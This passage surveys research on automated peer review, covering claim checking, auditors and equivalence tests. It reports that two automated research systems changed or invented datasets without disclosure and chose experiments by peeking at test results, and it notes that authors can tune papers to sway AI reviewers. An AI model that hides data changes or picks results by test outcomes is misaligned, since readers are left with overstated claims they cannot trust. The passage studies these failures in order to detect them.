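A normalized or averaged score still rests on a general impression of the paper. Claim checking replaces part of that impression with narrower questions about whether the table, proof, code or log behind each claim supports it.

The data-filter paper shows how checking claims against the tables limits the influence of wording. Its table supports the claim that accuracy rose by 1.2 points on one dataset, but not the claim that the filter is a general solution, because accuracy fell on another dataset. Adding "clearly" to either claim wouldn't change whether the table supports it. But only the code or the logs could reveal a dataset that the authors had left out.

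Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, measured how much difference such records make. They studied two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a task they invented so that the models could not know it from training. The systems had to find ways to sort sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule.

Both systems produced flaws that a reader could easily miss. They sometimes used part of a dataset, or made up a new one, without disclosing it. They also chose which experiments to pursue or report partly by looking at results on the test data, which should stay unused until the end. In one trial, each system had to pick the best of five experiments, and the researchers reversed the test results so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked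 that experiment before the reversal, but it picked it 49% of the time afterward. A paper about that experiment could overstate how well the method works even if every number in it were correct.

The researchers then had a language model look for flaws in a set of projects, half of them sound and half flawed. It was right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone, compared with 50% for guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code. A more capable model might not do much better from the manuscript alone, because the manuscript often lacks the information needed to detect these flaws. Models also miss some planted errors, but in those cases the paper does contain the evidence.

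*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025, preprint) reported lower overall figures (51.4% and 74.0%) but broke them down by type of flaw. A false alarm here is a flaw reported in a sound project.

| Flaw | Accuracy, manuscript only | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
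| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Reporting selected results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |

These false alarms would be a serious problem at a conference. If the four checks were independent, about three-quarters of sound projects would fail at least one of them. The balanced sample also makes alarms seem more reliable than they would be in practice. The auditor caught 78.3% of the flaws and raised false alarms on 30% of sound projects. At those rates, if only one project in ten had a given flaw, about 22% of the alarms for it would be correct. The later version of the auditor is more accurate, but a person would still need to follow up on its findings.

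The study has other limits, most of which Luo and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote separate detection rules for each flaw, so the auditor could miss unanticipated kinds of flaw. Every project used the same invented task. The researchers inserted some flaws by editing the code or logs, and those may be easier to spot than flaws that arise naturally. Few human researchers keep the complete records that an automated system can produce, and a dishonest author could edit the logs before submitting them.

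A claim checker's true precision is also hard to establish without people reading its reports, because some complaints that count as false alarms may be correct. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested audits of scientific code, reported results and data. It established the right answers with numerical tests for the code, by re-running the analysis for the results, and with planted faults for the data. The researchers then read 20 of the auditor's complaints about code that had passed its tests. Some identified real mismatches between the code and its description, while others came from contradictions in the benchmark's own instructions or from tests that were too weak.

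None of these audits tested whether claim checking makes a score less sensitive to wording. It should help only if the results of the checks determine the score. Liu and colleagues note that some reviewers in *BadScientist* raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. A conference could prevent this with a rule that, for instance, caps the soundness score when a main claim lacks support. The rule would depend on the checker's accuracy, and a false alarm could get a sound paper rejected.

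Some claims have no table or log to check against. Checking whether a result is new requires searching earlier work, and deciding whether it is important requires judgment. Framing affects both assessments, so it would still influence reviews at a conference that checked every number.

One way to limit the damage from false alarms is to check papers before submission. ICML ran such a trial in January 2026, when Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour. Only the authors saw the feedback, so a mistaken comment wasted some of their time but couldn't affect the decision. The trial was meant to improve papers rather than protect the reviewers, and an author who wants to keep an inflated claim can ignore the feedback.

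Liu and colleagues suggest a more radical change for suitable empirical work, based on the existing practice of registered reports. The conference would judge the question and the planned methods before anyone knows the results, and promise to publish if the authors follow the plan. Authors could then gain little by making a weak result sound strong, though they could still oversell the question. The proposal includes no measurements of how model reviewers would treat such plans.

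### Tests before a reviewer goes into use

A conference could also test an automated reviewer before relying on it, by checking that its score stays the same when only a paper's wording changes and falls when flaws are planted in the research. Both checks are needed because either is easy to pass alone. A reviewer that gives every paper a 7 would pass the first, and one that marks down every edited paper would pass the second.

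The first part calls for an equivalence test, because a noisy experiment can miss a real change in scores. The conference chooses the largest average change it will tolerate, and the reviewer passes only if the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Suppose the limit is 0.1 points and a model's scores vary by 0.5 points between runs. A reviewer whose true average change is zero then needs about 430 pairs of papers to have an 80% chance of passing. With noise as large as that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, it needs about 2,600. A large conference can afford either, since each review costs less than a dollar.

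None of the six models in the confidence experiment would pass this test if the rewrites compared assertive with cautious wording, since the smallest gap was 0.14 points. Several might pass if the rewrites compared native with non-native English. The choice of rewrites therefore matters as much as the tolerance, and a conference that tested only grammar and vocabulary could approve a reviewer with a large bias. The 12 systems that Dycke and Gurevych tested would have failed the second part of the test, because breaking a paper's reasoning didn't detectably lower the scores they gave.

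Baumann and colleagues propose three requirements for using AI in peer review at scale. First, organizers should try to manipulate the system, including by simple automatic rewriting, and should not let it influence decisions if this is easy. Second, they should show that error-detection tools are accurate and have acceptable false alarm rates. Third, they should publish the instructions, model versions and details of how the system fits into the review process.

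The third requirement partly conflicts with the first. Outsiders can't test a secret system, but publishing the model and its instructions lets authors tune their papers to it, and Kaneko's tuned abstracts gained most with the model they were tuned to. Publishing is still probably better, because secrecy removed only part of that gain and would also hide the system's other biases. Organizers should therefore design their tests on the assumption that authors know the system. They should also repeat the tests whenever the model changes, because Guo found that a new release can shift verdicts substantially.

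An automated reviewer that passed still wouldn't necessarily be fit to replace people. Baumann and colleagues also require an AI system to preserve the variety of opinions that human reviewers provide. They regard both conditions as necessary but not sufficient, because somebody must still be accountable for the decisions.

Experiments at two conferences will provide other evidence about AI reviewing. The NeurIPS experiment mentioned earlier offers reviewers two forms of model help, one open-ended and one with more structured guidance. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, assess the reviews without knowing which reviewers had help. EMNLP shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to their human reviewers, and does not use the AI reviews in its decisions. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026*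 (2026), the aim is to compare how useful and factually accurate the AI reviews are.

Neither experiment appears to have published results yet. Both should show whether people find the models helpful, but neither has the models review two wordings of the same paper, so they won't measure sensitivity to presentation. EMNLP could add such a test fairly easily, because reviewing a second version of each paper couldn't affect which papers are accepted.

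### When models grade the reviews

Developers often compare review systems by having another model grade the reviews. If that model gives higher grades to polished prose, a new system can seem to give better criticism when its reviews are only better written.

*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 measures of review quality that rely on a model's judgment. Language models produced 4,044 rewrites of 674 human reviews, with instructions to keep the judgments and arguments and change only the wording. Annotators checked 50 pairs, and in 94% of their answers they judged that the two versions gave an author essentially the same feedback. But 23 of the 29 measures changed significantly after rewriting, and only seven passed an equivalence test. One measure did both because its change was real but tiny. The statistical tests treat rewrites of the same review as independent, which overstates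 the certainty of the results, but many of the changes are too large for this to explain.

The grading models scored the rewritten reviews higher on some measures and lower on others. They scored 0.38 points higher for comprehensiveness on a five-point scale in one set of measures, but 1.19 points lower for depth of analysis on a ten-point scale in another. A developer could make a system look better or worse by choosing a different measure. The seven stable measures mostly concerned specific content, such as the number of actionable insights, while broad ratings of fairness, depth or overall quality tended to shift. This gives some support to claim checking and fixed forms, which also replace broad ratings with specific questions. However, the study concerns reviews rather than papers.

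Human graders may also be swayed by length. In the ICML experiment that Dudík describes, reviewers allowed limited help from a model wrote reviews 5.5% to 7% longer. Area chairs rated these reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and the extra length explained part of the difference.

This affects how much to conclude from King and Worthington's finding that AI reviews are better than those of human experts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases. The editors' agreement makes it unlikely that the result comes only from a model favoring machine-written prose, but editors and models may both favor polish. Counting the planted errors each review identifies would be a better test, because a review that misses an error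 would get no credit for fluent writing.
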